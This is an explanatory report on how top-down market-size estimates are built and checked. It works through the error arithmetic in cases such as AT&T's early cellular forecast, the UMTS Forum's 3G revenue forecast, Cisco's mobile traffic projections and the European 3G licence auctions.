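# Market-size estimates for new technologies and how they turned out: mobile data, ride-hailing, self-driving cars and generative AI

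## How a top-down market estimate is made and how it can be checked

A top-down market estimate gives the yearly value of a market by starting with a whole population, or an existing pool of spending, and multiplying it by assumed shares and prices. Start-ups show such estimates to investors, and companies that sell shares to the public print them in their prospectuses. Airbnb, the home-rental platform, included one in the presentation it used to raise $600,000 in 2008. According to Failory's *The Pitch Deck Airbnb Used to Raise $600K*, the founders started with all trips booked worldwide, narrowed them to budget trips booked online, and assumed that Airbnb would win 15% of those, or 84 million trips. A 10% commission, averaging $25 a trip, would then bring in $2.1 billion of revenue. Airbnb's revenue in 2019 was $4.7 billion, more than twice that figure.

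### The formula

In general form the calculation is:

yearly market revenue = people or units × penetration × use per adopter × price

Penetration is the share of potential users who have adopted the product, or the share of potential use that it accounts for. Use per adopter is the number of trips, calls or pills each adopter buys in a year. Forecasters often combine use and price into average revenue per user (ARPU), which is revenue divided by the number of users, usually per month. Multiplying the market's revenue by a seller's share gives that company's revenue.

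Drug forecasters fill in the chain most fully. *Total Addressable Market* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2015), a Credit Suisse research report, uses statins, which lower cholesterol, as its example. Of 320 million Americans, more than a fifth had high cholesterol, 56 million were eligible to consider a statin, and 25 million took one. Use per adopter also matters, because about half of patients prescribed a lipid-lowering drug stop within six months, and only 40% still take it after a year. A forecaster who assumed a year's pills for each prescription would therefore greatly overestimate the market, even with the right price.

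A bottom-up estimate starts from observed customers, sales, capacity and prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its guide for businesses, considers this method more accurate because it uses a company's own data, whereas a top-down estimate uses outside analysts' figures, which may be out of date or describe a slightly different market. That is fair for a product that has been on sale for some years. But a new product has few customers, and they may be unusual. A company that multiplies their spending by a whole population is again making a top-down estimate, with one observed number in it.

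WeWork, which leases offices and rents out desks in them, made roughly this kind of estimate in the prospectus for its planned share sale in 2019. It counted every desk job in its American cities and, abroad, everyone in occupations such as manager, technician or clerk, and arrived at 255 million potential members in 280 cities. It multiplied that number by its average revenue per membership, which it put at $6,320 for illustration, and got $1.6 trillion a year. It also multiplied the same 255 million by what employers already spend on office space, about $11,700 per employee, and got $3.0 trillion, almost twice as much.

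### Ceilings and the smaller markets inside them

Both of WeWork's figures are total addressable markets. The total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it served every customer in the market as the seller defines it, so it is an upper limit. WeWork estimated its penetration of those 280 cities at 0.2%, and its revenue was running at $3.3 billion a year, which is about 0.2% of $1.6 trillion. Mauboussin and Callahan use a stricter definition, which counts only the revenue a company could win while still creating value for its shareholders. They say few of the executives and investors who use the term define it properly.

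The serviceable addressable market (SAM) is the part of the TAM that the seller's present products and reach could serve, and the serviceable obtainable market (SOM) is the part that the seller can realistically expect to win. Airbnb's 2008 deck has all three figures. The TAM is every trip in the world, the SAM is the budget trips booked online (about 560 million, if 84 million is 15% of them), and the SOM is the 84 million. Sources use the labels differently. In Boston University's *Market sizing Meet SAM and TAM* (2022), "addressable" covers only the customers a seller can realistically reach, and the larger figure is the total *available* market.

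A company that estimates its own market chooses how broadly to define it, and can later change the definition. When Jack Welch retired from General Electric in 2001, the company's share of its TAM was under 10%, half of what it had been in the early 1980s, although its businesses had done well. Mauboussin and Callahan attribute the fall to the company's decision to define its market much more broadly. Airbnb also broadened its definition. Its 2020 prospectus put its SAM at $1.5 trillion and its TAM at $3.4 trillion, of which $1.4 trillion was for "experiences" such as tours and classes. In NYU Stern's *The Sharing Economy Comes Home*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran placed the real market for stays somewhere between the $600 billion hotel business and Airbnb's upper figure of about $2 trillion, and called the experiences number "more fictional than even aspirational".

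More broadly, Damodaran complains that companies give a TAM with little justification and no timeline. NYU Stern's *Triggered Disclosures* proposes that a company that quotes a TAM should also have to state the existing market, the steps that lead from that market to the TAM, and the market share it expects, and should keep reporting these figures after the share sale. The market-share forecast matters most, because without it a company loses nothing by making the TAM as large as it likes.

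### What counts as revenue

Platforms add a complication because most of the money customers pay through them goes to someone else. Gross bookings are everything customers pay through a platform, including what goes to drivers, restaurants and carriers, and the take rate is the share the platform keeps. Fortune (2025) reported that Uber had gross bookings of $49.74 billion and revenue of $13.47 billion in one quarter, a take rate of about 27%. At that rate, comparing a forecast of bookings with actual revenue would show an error of almost four times even if the forecast was accurate. Airbnb's take rate before 2020 was steadier and lower, at 12–13%. If its $1.5 trillion SAM counts what travellers pay, as the comparison with hotels implies, Airbnb would keep somewhat less than $200 billion from serving all of it.

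Young companies also like to quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Methods of scaling vary. Anthropic, the AI developer, multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions times 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted in Willison (2026). For a growing company, the run rate is higher than the year's actual revenue. If sales double smoothly over a calendar year, December's sales times 12 are about 35% more than the year's total.

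The bigger problem is deciding whose sales to count. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained why OpenAI's annualised revenue could be given as either $50 billion or $70 billion. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own share. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

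### Splitting an error into its factors

Because the estimate is a product, the error is a product too:

forecast ÷ outcome = (forecast users ÷ actual users) × (forecast price ÷ actual price)

with one more ratio for every further factor in the chain. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 million users to pay $50 a year each, a market of $5 billion. In the event 200 million users pay $10 each, and the market is $2 billion. The forecast was 2.5 times too high. The ratio for users is 0.5 and the ratio for price is 5, and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. So the forecaster overshot the market while expecting only half the adoption that took place, and a critic who concluded that nobody wanted the product would have it backwards.

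If the price had settled at $25, the total would have been exactly right even though both inputs were wrong by a factor of two, and checking the total alone would not have revealed the errors.

Dividing the forecast by the actual figure works better here than subtracting one from the other. The forecast missed by $3 billion, but the amount due to price depends on whether one corrects price or the number of users first. The $40 price gap is worth $4 billion at the forecast number of users and $8 billion at the actual number. The ratios are the same in either order.

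Airbnb's 2008 estimate can be split in the same way. The founders' deck put revenue at $2.1 billion, which is 0.45 times the $4.7 billion the company made in 2019. They assumed a commission of 10%, which is 0.8 times the roughly 12.5% the company came to keep. The remaining factor of 0.56 is the ratio between the value of bookings in the deck, about $21 billion, and the 2019 value of some $38 billion. The estimate was too low mostly because it underestimated bookings, and to a lesser extent the commission.

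Errors also cancel across forecasts, which can make forecasters as a group look more accurate than they are. In a study summarised by Mauboussin and Callahan, researchers at the consultancy McKinsey compared more than 1,700 forecasts by brokers of peak sales for 260 drugs with actual peak sales. The median error was 4%, but almost two-thirds of the forecasts missed by 40% or more, some too high and some too low.

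### Price elasticity

The two errors in the invented market may well have a common cause, since a lower price brings in more users. Price elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if elasticity is below 1. For large cuts it is easier to work out how much sales must grow to keep revenue the same. When Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro cigarettes by 20% in April 1993, it needed 25% more sales to do so. A fall from $50 to $10 needs five times as many sales. In the invented market users only doubled, so revenue shrank, which implies an elasticity of about 0.43 if price was the sole reason for the growth. Elasticity also changes as a market fills up. There is a limit to how much people can eat, drink or use, and close to that limit a price cut brings in few extra sales. This is where a price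 collapse is most likely, meaning a fall in the price per unit so steep that revenue shrinks or grows far less than use.

### The adoption curve

Penetration rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as the remaining non-users run out. The usual way to model it comes from Frank Bass, a marketing professor who worked it out in the 1960s:

new adopters in a year = (p + q × N ÷ m) × (m − N)

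N is the number of adopters so far and m is the number there will eventually be. The coefficient p stands for people who adopt without knowing any other user, and q for people who copy others. One study of past products found averages of 0.037 for p and 0.327 for q. With 500 eventual adopters and 100 so far, the first bracket is about 0.102 and the second is 400, so about 41 people adopt in the next year. In the first year the formula gives 18 or 19. The yearly number peaks at about 50 and then declines because fewer people are left to adopt, even though the influence of existing users keeps growing.

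Because of this shape, a forecast depends heavily on the starting date. The table uses the average coefficients for a forecast that is correct except that the product arrives three years later than assumed.

| Years after the forecast launch | Share of eventual adopters, forecast | Share of eventual adopters, actual | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 77% | 49% | 1.6 |
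| 15 | 97% | 89% | 1.1 |

The same delay in adoption makes a forecast look far too high after five years and nearly exact after fifteen. The early error is larger when growth is faster. If adoption doubles every year, a three-year delay makes the forecast eight times too high.

The error also narrowed in Bass's own forecast for satellite television in the United States, though this forecast was too low rather than too high. In 1992 he assumed that 16% of homes with a television would eventually subscribe, at the pace cable television had shown in the 1980s. He forecast 0.88 million homes for 1995, 24% below the actual 1.15 million, and 9.4 million for 1999, 6% below the actual figure of just under 10.0 million. The number of homes is easier to forecast than revenue, which also depends on price.

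Forecasters also make mistakes in the middle of the adoption curve, when they assume that steep growth will continue. American makers of colour televisions made this mistake in the 1960s and built capacity for 14 million sets a year by 1968, when sales peaked at 6 million. The speed at which earlier products were adopted is also an uncertain guide to the speed of later ones. Innovations that reached 5% of American households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual adoption, while those that reached 5% in 1980 took 6.9 years.

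### Rules for checking an estimate

A forecast can only be checked against an outcome for the same date. In January 2007 Steve Jobs said that Apple would try to take 1% of the mobile phone market with the iPhone, or 10 million phones. Some people took the target to cover 2007 and 2008 together, until Apple's chief operating officer, Tim Cook, confirmed that Jobs had meant 2008 alone (Elmer-DeWitt, *Apple's new target*, 2008). By then the market had grown, and 1% of it was 12.8 million phones. Apple sold more than 10 million iPhones in the phone's second year, according to Fortune (2017). Sales had reached 231 million by 2015, but that figure can't be used to check a target for 2008.

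The two figures being compared must also use the same definition. Bookings should not be compared with revenue, or a calendar-year total with a run rate, and sales through partners should be counted in both figures or in neither.

The estimate and the outcome also have to be on the same currency basis. Fortune (2024) reported that exchange rates weighed on Uber's ride business in a quarter when gross bookings were $41 billion against an expected $41.2 billion. Currency alone could explain a gap that small. A fair check converts both figures at one exchange rate and, over long periods, adjusts for inflation. At 2.5% a year, prices rise by 64% in twenty years, so a forecast in the prices of its own day looks too low against later figures even if it was right in real terms.

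A total addressable market (TAM) is a ceiling on sales, not a forecast. It has no date or expected share, so a seller that reaches 0.2% of it has not proved it wrong. Readers can check whether the population and the price were real and whether the market's boundary made sense. Companies that sell shares, now including AI developers, routinely have their lawyers hedge such figures. *Market, Industry, and Other Data*, the law firm Cooley's template for American prospectuses, includes standard wording to the effect that the publications behind the market data do not guarantee that their information is accurate and that results could differ materially.

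Before an estimate's target date arrives, one can check only its progress, and the useful question is how much growth it still needs. The revenue forecasts made in 2000 and 2001 for 3G mobile services can be marked right or wrong because their target dates have long passed. A company with $10 billion of sales that expects $1 trillion in ten years has to grow by 58% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan collected more than 1,200 cases of companies that started with sales of $6 billion to $13 billion. Over ten years their sales grew by an average of less than 3% a year after inflation, and none grew by more than 40% a year. The sample ends before 2015, so it leaves out the AI developers, whose early growth has been unusually fast. The comparison can show that an estimate is improbable, but whether the estimate was right can be known only at its target date.

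## The 3G mobile data forecast of 2000–2001

In the early 1980s AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, had an estimate that 900,000 Americans would subscribe to cellular telephones in 2000. About 109 million did, and the estimate became the most famous wrong forecast in telecommunications. By 2000 the mobile industry had come to expect growth. Its next big forecast, for third-generation (3G) networks built to carry data as well as calls, was that operators would be earning more than $300 billion a year from 3G by 2010. The data part of that forecast was within 10% of what operators actually earned from mobile data, but mostly because of revenue from text messages, which the forecast had not counted.

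### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

Accounts differ on who made the earlier forecast and when. Sheldon Hochheiser, a historian at the engineers' association IEEE, wrote in IEEE-USA InSight that the consultancy McKinsey produced it for AT&T in 1983. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* also names McKinsey and AT&T, but dates the forecast to 1980 and reports a conclusion that the technology was not worth pursuing. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in about 1994, credited AT&T's own research arm, Bell Labs. The cable television entrepreneur Craig McCaw came across the figure in an AT&T document in 1981, which would rule out 1983. AT&T therefore probably had the number by the early 1980s, but the evidence that McKinsey supplied it is weaker than the story's fame suggests. These accounts give the forecast without the arithmetic behind it, so they can't be used to work out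 how much of the error came from the number of users and how much from price.

AT&T had some evidence from a trial in Chicago. Its subsidiary Illinois Bell started running a system there in January 1979, which went on to serve 2,000 real customers. Davis writes in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that AT&T wanted to predict how many businesses of each type would subscribe and how strongly they would respond to price. If the 900,000 figure came from this trial, it was an estimate of demand for car telephones. Hochheiser confirms that AT&T saw cellular as a better way to serve moving vehicles.

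Other forecasts of the time were not much higher. Many early estimates assumed that 1% or 2% of people would subscribe and that the total would stay under a million until 1990, according to RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999). Leinster (1984), in *Mobile phones*, expected nearly a million by 1990 even if prices did not fall. Early in 1984, a marketing director at Telephone and Data Systems predicted more than 2 million by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008). Subscribers passed 900,000 in 1987, thirteen years before the end of the century. Anderson (1995), in *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry*, gave Congress official counts of 5.3 million for 1990 and over 25 million for February 1995. In 1993, analysts were laughing at the old forecasts, but they had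 expected the total to reach 25 million by 1997, about two years later than it did.

RCR Wireless gives 97 million subscribers for 2000, and Hochheiser gives 109 million. The two figures probably come from different months, since the industry was adding more than 2 million subscribers a month and the gap is about half a year's growth.

After the early forecasts, prices fell and the mix of customers changed. A portable phone cost about $4,000 in 1984 and under $100 ten years later. Sheth and Sisodia put monthly revenue per subscriber at $197 in 1985 and about $70 in 1994. Personal users bought 25% of the phones sold in 1988, and by 1994 they made up almost 47% of customers. Despite the lower prices, the market grew. Between 1985 and 1998, the number of subscribers rose more than 170-fold and service revenue about 85-fold, from $354 million to nearly $30 billion.

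AT&T lost its cellular business in the break-up of the company on 1 January 1984, when the settlement classed cellular as a local service and gave local services to seven regional companies. This does not fit well with the popular story that AT&T abandoned cellular because of the forecast, and neither does its 1979 offer to build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years of getting permission. Low expectations may have made the loss easier to accept, and according to RCR Wireless, AT&T could justify it to shareholders at the time. In the 1990s AT&T paid about $12 billion for McCaw's company to get back into cellular.

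McCaw had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same forecast of 900,000 subscribers. Licences were then selling for about $4.50 per inhabitant of the area they covered. The forecast implied that one American in 310 would subscribe by 2000, which put the price at some $1,400 per eventual subscriber, or about seven months of revenue at the 1985 average. The licences therefore looked cheap even on a forecast that was too low by a factor of 120.

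### How the UMTS Forum reached $321 billion

The UMTS Forum was an association of mobile manufacturers, operators and regulators, named after the Universal Mobile Telecommunications System, the 3G standard that European operators adopted. In early 2001 the Forum's chairman presented a market study with figures from the research firm Telecompetition. *The UMTS Third Generation Market* (Eylert, 2001) forecast that operators would retain $322 billion in revenue in 2010 and about $1 trillion over the decade. These figures exclude whatever operators would pass on to publishers and other partners.

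*The trillion dollar revenue opportunity of UMTS* (Sidenbladh, 2001), a presentation of the updated study later that year, explains the method most clearly. Sidenbladh was vice chair of the Forum and headed the EU office of Ericsson, which makes network equipment. The forecasters started with existing forecasts of mobile subscribers worldwide and applied a substitution rate, the share who would have moved to 3G, which was 28% for 2010. They then assumed an adoption rate for each service among 3G subscribers. They based prices on the known willingness to pay for "analog services", which presumably means analogous services that people were already buying, and assumed that the price of every service would fall significantly over the period.

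Apart from ordinary calls, the services were:

- customised infotainment, meaning personalised news and entertainment
- access to company networks
- access to the internet
- multimedia messages for consumers and for businesses
- location-based services
- enhanced or "rich" voice

The forecast was that ordinary calls, or "simple voice", would bring in $88 billion in 2010 and everything else would bring in $233 billion, for a total of $321 billion. The average 3G subscriber was expected to spend about $30 a month on data.

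These figures are enough to recover the number of users behind the forecast:

$233 billion ÷ ($30 × 12) ≈ 650 million 3G subscribers

650 million ÷ 0.28 ≈ 2.3 billion mobile subscribers

The result is approximate because the $233 billion includes rich voice, which the $30 for data may not. Sidenbladh also said that non-voice services would make up two-thirds of 3G revenue, or about $214 billion. Using that amount instead gives 590 million 3G subscribers and 2.1 billion in all.

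The forecast appeared at a bad time for the industry. Sidenbladh himself began with the operators' heavy spending on licences, doubts about whether handsets would arrive in time, and customers' poor experience with WAP, an early way of reading web pages on a phone. The update changed the expected pace of uptake in the first years but the long-term figures only slightly. Tech Monitor thought the method looked sound but the headline number looked optimistic, as one would expect from an association whose members had staked their survival on 3G. It also cited the research firm Datamonitor, which expected operators to wait at least seven years after launch for a return on their investment.

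### The outcome in 2010

The research firm Informa estimated that operators worldwide earned $253 billion from non-voice services in 2010. The Forum's forecast of $233 billion was 8% lower, so by the simplest test it was very accurate.

But Informa's figure covers all mobile phones, including those on older networks, and it includes text messages. Text messages brought in $114.6 billion in 2010, according to Communications Africa's *From revenues to emerging trends, mobile messaging is still a surprising market*. The Forum's 3G services did not include ordinary texts, which needed no 3G network. Without texts, the 2010 total is about $138 billion.

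The two figures may come from different compilers with different definitions, but the subtraction is probably not far off. Communications Africa forecast that text and picture messages would make up 55.7% of mobile data revenue in 2011. With text revenue forecast at $126.8 billion that year and picture messages at least at their 2010 level, this implies total data revenue of roughly $290 billion, a plausible increase from Informa's $253 billion for 2010.

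The number of 3G users is harder to establish. The UMTS Forum's *WCDMA & HSPA reach 500 Million customers* (2010) announced half a billion subscriptions in January 2010, but this count covers only the forum's own family of standards and misses growth during the rest of the year. *Overestimating Wireless Demand* (Mehta and Musey, 2015) cites a broader estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, of 2.3 billion mobile broadband subscriptions at the end of 2014, almost five times as many as in 2008. If subscriptions grew at a constant rate between those dates, there would have been about 800 million in 2010.

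The table compares the forecast with these figures. The monthly revenue for 2010 is the $138 billion spread over 800 million subscriptions.

| | Forecast for 2010 | Outcome in 2010 | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mobile subscriptions | 2.3 billion | 5.3 billion | 0.43 |
| Share on 3G | 28% | about 15% | 1.9 |
| 3G subscriptions | 650 million | about 800 million | 0.81 |
| Monthly data revenue per 3G subscription, without texts | $30 | about $14 | 2.1 |
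| Yearly data revenue, without texts | $233 billion | about $138 billion | 1.7 |

The forecasters predicted less than half the actual number of mobile subscriptions, but almost twice the actual share on 3G. These errors nearly cancelled, so their forecast of 3G users was about a fifth too low. The larger error was in revenue per user, which they forecast at about twice the actual figure. As a result, their forecast of data revenue excluding texts was 70% too high. Actual revenue from text messages, which they had left out, almost exactly equalled the difference.

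The $14 figure is probably still too high, because it credits 3G subscribers with all the data revenue that operators earned from older phones. But 3G users also sent texts, some of which may have replaced the multimedia messages in the forecast. Crediting 3G users with 15% of text revenue, in line with their share of subscriptions, would add $17 billion and lower the overall ratio from 1.7 to 1.5. Using only the 500 million subscriptions of January 2010 would raise monthly revenue per user to $23, still short of $30. The forecast of revenue per user was too high under all of these assumptions, though the size of the error depends on which subscriptions and revenue are counted.

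Many people had two SIM cards, so the 5.3 billion connections served fewer than 5.3 billion users. If the forecasters were counting people rather than subscriptions, they underestimated the number of mobile users by less than the table suggests. The $30 may also be in 2001 prices. If so, adjusting it for American inflation would raise it by about 25% and make the error in revenue per user larger.

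Telecompetition had also charted average revenue with 50% or 70% of subscribers on 3G. The actual share was about 15%, lower than in any of its 3G scenarios. This did little harm to the UMTS Forum's members, because 15% of a much larger total number of subscribers was more 3G customers than they had planned for.

In predicting how people would use their phones, the forecast was most clearly wrong about voice. It had non-voice services overtaking voice among 3G subscribers by the third year, or 2004 according to RCR Wireless' *UMTS Forum makes 3G predictions*. In 2010 voice still supplied almost three-quarters of the $965 billion that mobile operators earned worldwide. That total includes revenue from billions of older phones, so it is not a fair test by itself. Japan, which had the first commercial 3G network, is a better test. Non-voice services brought in 49% of service revenue at NTT Docomo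 in 2010, 45% at KDDI and 54% at SoftBank, which claimed to be the first operator in the world to earn more from non-voice services than from voice.

### Why revenue per user was too high

The forecasters had allowed for falling prices, so their error more likely came from how they calculated the total price. They estimated a price for each service from what people already paid for something similar, then added up the results. That works if the operator sells each service. But once a phone could open any website, most of these services became uses of a single data connection, which the customer paid for once.

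Sidenbladh had predicted part of this. He said that operators would lose their direct relationship with customers, have to share revenue with partners, and compete with third parties for the same users. The forecast left out extra revenue for services that customers would come to expect as part of their package. He also warned that high subscriber numbers without a revenue stream did not guarantee a sustainable business. The forecasters did not expect that operators would be able to charge for so few services.

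Customised infotainment was forecast to be the largest source of consumer revenue. In one of the study's business models, operators would choose the content, sell it through portals (phone menus of their own and their partners' pages) and add the charge to the phone bill. But customers could bypass these portals by using the open web, and after Apple opened its App Store in 2008 they could also buy software and information from the phone's maker. Communications Africa reported a forecast of $9.5 billion for all mobile applications in 2011, against $58.1 billion for mobile broadband. By that forecast, customers would spend about six times as much on the connection as on applications. Much of the application money did not go to operators.

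Picture messaging did better than its reputation suggests. Operators carried 248.7 billion multimedia messages in 2010 and earned $32.5 billion from them, about 13 cents each. That was more than mobile applications and mobile music earned together, and among non-voice services only texts earned more. The forecast was right that picture messaging would be a significant source of revenue, though not necessarily about the amount.

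Revenue from text and picture messages was vulnerable because a cheaper substitute was already in use. Mobile instant messaging had more than 311 million users at the end of 2010 and brought in $6.8 billion that year, about $22 per user. A message or picture sent through an application such as WhatsApp, launched in 2009, travels over the data connection, so the sender pays nothing extra. This threatened text revenue more than picture revenue, because texts earned more than three times as much. In Spain and Germany, revenue from mobile data other than messaging had already overtaken text revenue by 2010.

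The forecast total was nearly correct, but almost half of the $253 billion came from a service that the forecast did not include and that 3G phones made easier to replace.

### Falling revenue per user in Europe

Sidenbladh had presented 3G data as the key to reversing the decline in ARPU, and the study expected Europe and North America to have the highest 3G revenue per inhabitant. But ARPU across the 27 countries of the European Union fell from €25 a month in 2007 to €20 in 2010, according to GSMA Intelligence's *European mobile ARPU falls 20%*. Non-messaging data revenue doubled over those three years but was still just under €3 a month per subscriber. Even if all of it had come from the forecast's 28% of subscribers, each would have paid about €11 ($14) a month, less than half of the expected $30.

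GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' trade association, attributed the fall in revenue per subscription mainly to the price of calls, which dropped from 16 to 14 euro cents a minute. That can explain only part of the fall. Non-voice revenue rose by about €1, to €6, so voice revenue must have fallen from about €20 to €14, or 30%, while the price per minute fell by only an eighth. The rest must come from fewer minutes per subscription or from lower charges of other kinds. Second SIM cards would reduce the minutes per subscription, since they divide one person's calls between two subscriptions.

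The results also varied between countries. Vodafone's voice revenue in Germany fell by £404 million between 2009 and 2010, while its non-voice revenue rose by only £225 million. In Britain, a £314 million gain from messaging and data more than offset a £262 million fall in voice revenue. Only 17% of Vodafone's European customers had a smartphone at the end of 2010, and fewer than half of those had a data contract. Forecasters had expected a mature mobile data market in 2010, but adoption was still at an early stage.

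### Forecasts of mobile traffic

After the smartphone arrived, regulators and operators began to worry about the volume of data, because networks need radio spectrum to carry it. Cisco, which makes network equipment, published the most widely cited forecasts. It multiplied the number of connections and devices by an adoption rate for each application, the minutes of use, and the data used per minute. A top-down market estimate uses the same method, with price in place of data per minute.

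Mehta, a doctoral candidate, and Musey, the president of a consultancy, compared Cisco's forecasts with its own later measurements and updated projections. In the seven most recent forecasts they found 19 overestimates and 10 underestimates. The overestimates were also larger, averaging 103 petabytes a month compared with 81 for the underestimates (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). In the worst case, Cisco predicted in February 2012 that traffic in Western Europe would reach 366 petabytes that December. A year later it put the figure at 181, which some analysts still considered too high.

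The evidence for a general upward bias is weaker than it first appears. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, 19 or more of the 29 comparisons would show overestimates about 7% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because successive forecasts cover many of the same years and share the same assumptions. Some compare one Cisco projection with a later one, which shows that Cisco revised its forecast but not that the later figure was right.

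Other forecasts were too high or too low. An ITU report of 2011 found that the agency's 2005 traffic projections had been too low. Mehta and Musey suspect that its much higher spectrum estimates of 2006 were partly a reaction to this. Among the forecasts the ITU collected for 2011 to 2015, the two highest came from equipment makers, Cisco and Alcatel-Lucent, and the two lowest from independent research firms, Informa and Analysys Mason. Equipment makers sell more when operators get new spectrum, but four forecasts are too few to show that this explains the difference. A forecast that consultants made for Ofcom, the British regulator, contained a much larger error. After criticism, the consultants cut their figure for demand per square kilometre by a factor of 1,000, and Ofcom did not explain the change.

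These errors mattered because governments used the forecasts. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission averaged three private forecasts, of which Cisco's was the highest, and predicted that operators would be 275 megahertz short of spectrum by 2014. Traffic grew more slowly than the Commission had projected. American operators carried the growth without significant use of spectrum allocated after 2008 and left part of the spectrum they already had almost unused.

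Traffic also depends on what operators charge, so a traffic forecast is partly a price forecast. Between 2007 and 2010, most American operators sold unlimited data for a fairly low monthly fee. They later moved customers to capped plans, and when some brought back unlimited plans in 2013, traffic growth picked up. Mehta and Musey attribute the pickup to spare capacity, which operators could fill at almost no cost.

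Even where traffic fell short of the forecasts, it grew much faster than revenue. Cisco measured 69% growth in worldwide traffic in 2014. Informa had expected non-voice revenue to rise from $253 billion in 2010 to $453 billion in 2015, or about 12% a year. At those two rates, operators' revenue per gigabyte would fall by about a third in a year.

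## The European 3G licence auctions

European operators paid for 3G licences years before they earned anything from the networks. Nine western European governments auctioned licences between March 2000 and September 2001, raising more than $100 billion (Klemperer 2002, *How (Not) to Run Auctions*). That was about a tenth of the UMTS Forum's $1 trillion forecast for the decade, and the winners still had to build the networks. The forecast came out after the two most expensive auctions, so it probably had little influence on the bidding. Bidders in Britain had their own business plans, which the government never saw.

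### The British auction

Britain held the first auction. It had four mobile operators (Vodafone, BT Cellnet, Orange and One2One) and offered five licences, valid until the end of 2021. No company could win more than one. The government reserved licence A, the largest, for a newcomer, which guaranteed a fifth operator and gave outsiders a reason to bid. Thirteen companies bid, nine of them outsiders.

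Binmore and Klemperer, who had advised the government on the auction rules, describe them in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2002). All five licences were on sale at once. In each round, a company that already held the top bid on a licence did nothing. Every other company had to raise the price of a licence of its choice by a minimum percentage or leave the auction, though each could sit out three rounds. Everyone saw all the bids. A bidder who thought one licence had become too expensive could switch to another, so the prices of the three smallest licences ended within 2.5% of each other.

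In April 1999 the British government's adviser, the bank N M Rothschild, estimated that the licences might raise about £1.5 billion. In January 2000 it revised this to between £1 billion and £3 billion. The highest outside estimate cited in the National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001) was £6 billion, which Lehman Brothers published shortly after bidding began. The auction raised £22.5 billion, more than seven times the top of Rothschild's range. Rothschild said it had built its model to compare licence terms, not to predict the proceeds. There had been no earlier 3G auction to use as a benchmark.

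| Licence | Paired spectrum (MHz) | Winner | Reserve price | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (newcomers only) | 2 × 15 | TIW | £125 million | £4.39 billion |
| B | 2 × 15 | Vodafone | £107 million | £5.96 billion |
| C | 2 × 10 | BT | £89 million | £4.03 billion |
| D | 2 × 10 | One2One | £89 million | £4.00 billion |
| E | 2 × 10 | Orange | £89 million | £4.10 billion |

No bidder withdrew until round 94, when the cheapest licence passed £2 billion. Several bidders had secured funding only up to that amount, and four more newcomers left almost at once. The price had doubled again by the time the last of the other three losing bidders withdrew. The Spanish operator Telefónica stopped at £3.67 billion and NTL, a cable company bidding in partnership with France Telecom, at £3.97 billion. The auction closed on 27 April 2000, after 150 rounds.

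### Germany and the rest of Europe

The German government let the bidders decide how many licences there would be. In July and August 2000 it auctioned twelve blocks of spectrum. Each winner had to take two or three, so there could be four, five or six winners. Seven companies took part, and Debitel left when the price per inhabitant was 55% of the British level. The remaining six could have ended the auction there by taking two blocks each. But Deutsche Telekom and Mannesmann, which Vodafone had just bought, kept bidding for a third block, apparently to drive out a weaker rival. They gave up at 94% of the British level, and all six companies won two blocks each.

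In a separate article, Klemperer (2002) put the combined British and German proceeds at $80 billion, which leaves about $46 billion for Germany. On these figures, the same six companies could have had the same amount of spectrum for about $19 billion less. In *Some Observations on the British and German 3G Telecom Auctions* (2002), Klemperer attributes the extra spending to mistrust between the two leaders, and suggests that their managers may have cared more about not doing worse than the other company than about profit. He has only anecdotal evidence of their motives.

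The other auctions raised much less per inhabitant:

| Country | Auction ended | Bidders | Licences | Euros per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April 2000 | 13 | 5 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 6 | 5 | 170 |
| Germany | August 2000 | 7 | 6 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 6 | 5 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | December 2000 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
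| Belgium | March 2001 | 3 | 4 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 3 | 4 | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 5 | 4 | 95 |

Auction design explains much of the variation among the 2000 auctions. The Dutch government offered five licences in a country with five operators, so outsiders had little hope of winning. Most joined forces with an existing operator, and the only newcomer to bid stopped bidding after a rival threatened to sue it. The auction raised less than €3 billion, while the government had forecast almost €10 billion based on the British result. The Swiss government allowed last-minute joint bids, and the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the auction. Five days before the scheduled start, the Swiss regulator was still predicting about €400 per inhabitant, 20 times what the auction raised.

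Klemperer helped design the British auction, so he had an interest in blaming design for failures elsewhere. But his argument has support from Denmark, which used sealed bids to give newcomers a better chance and raised almost twice what most analysts expected. Design determined how close the price came to the most that bidders were willing to pay, but it does not explain why they were willing to pay so much.

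### The winner's curse

When a licence is worth about the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much, the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated its value most. Economists call the resulting loss the winner's curse.

Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth £3 billion, and nine bidders' estimates fall at random between £1 billion and £5 billion. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about £4.6 billion and the second highest £4.2 billion. If everyone bids up to their own estimate, the winner pays about £4.2 billion and loses £1.2 billion. With three bidders, the winner would break even on average. Careful bidders therefore stop below their own estimates, and earlier the more rivals they have.

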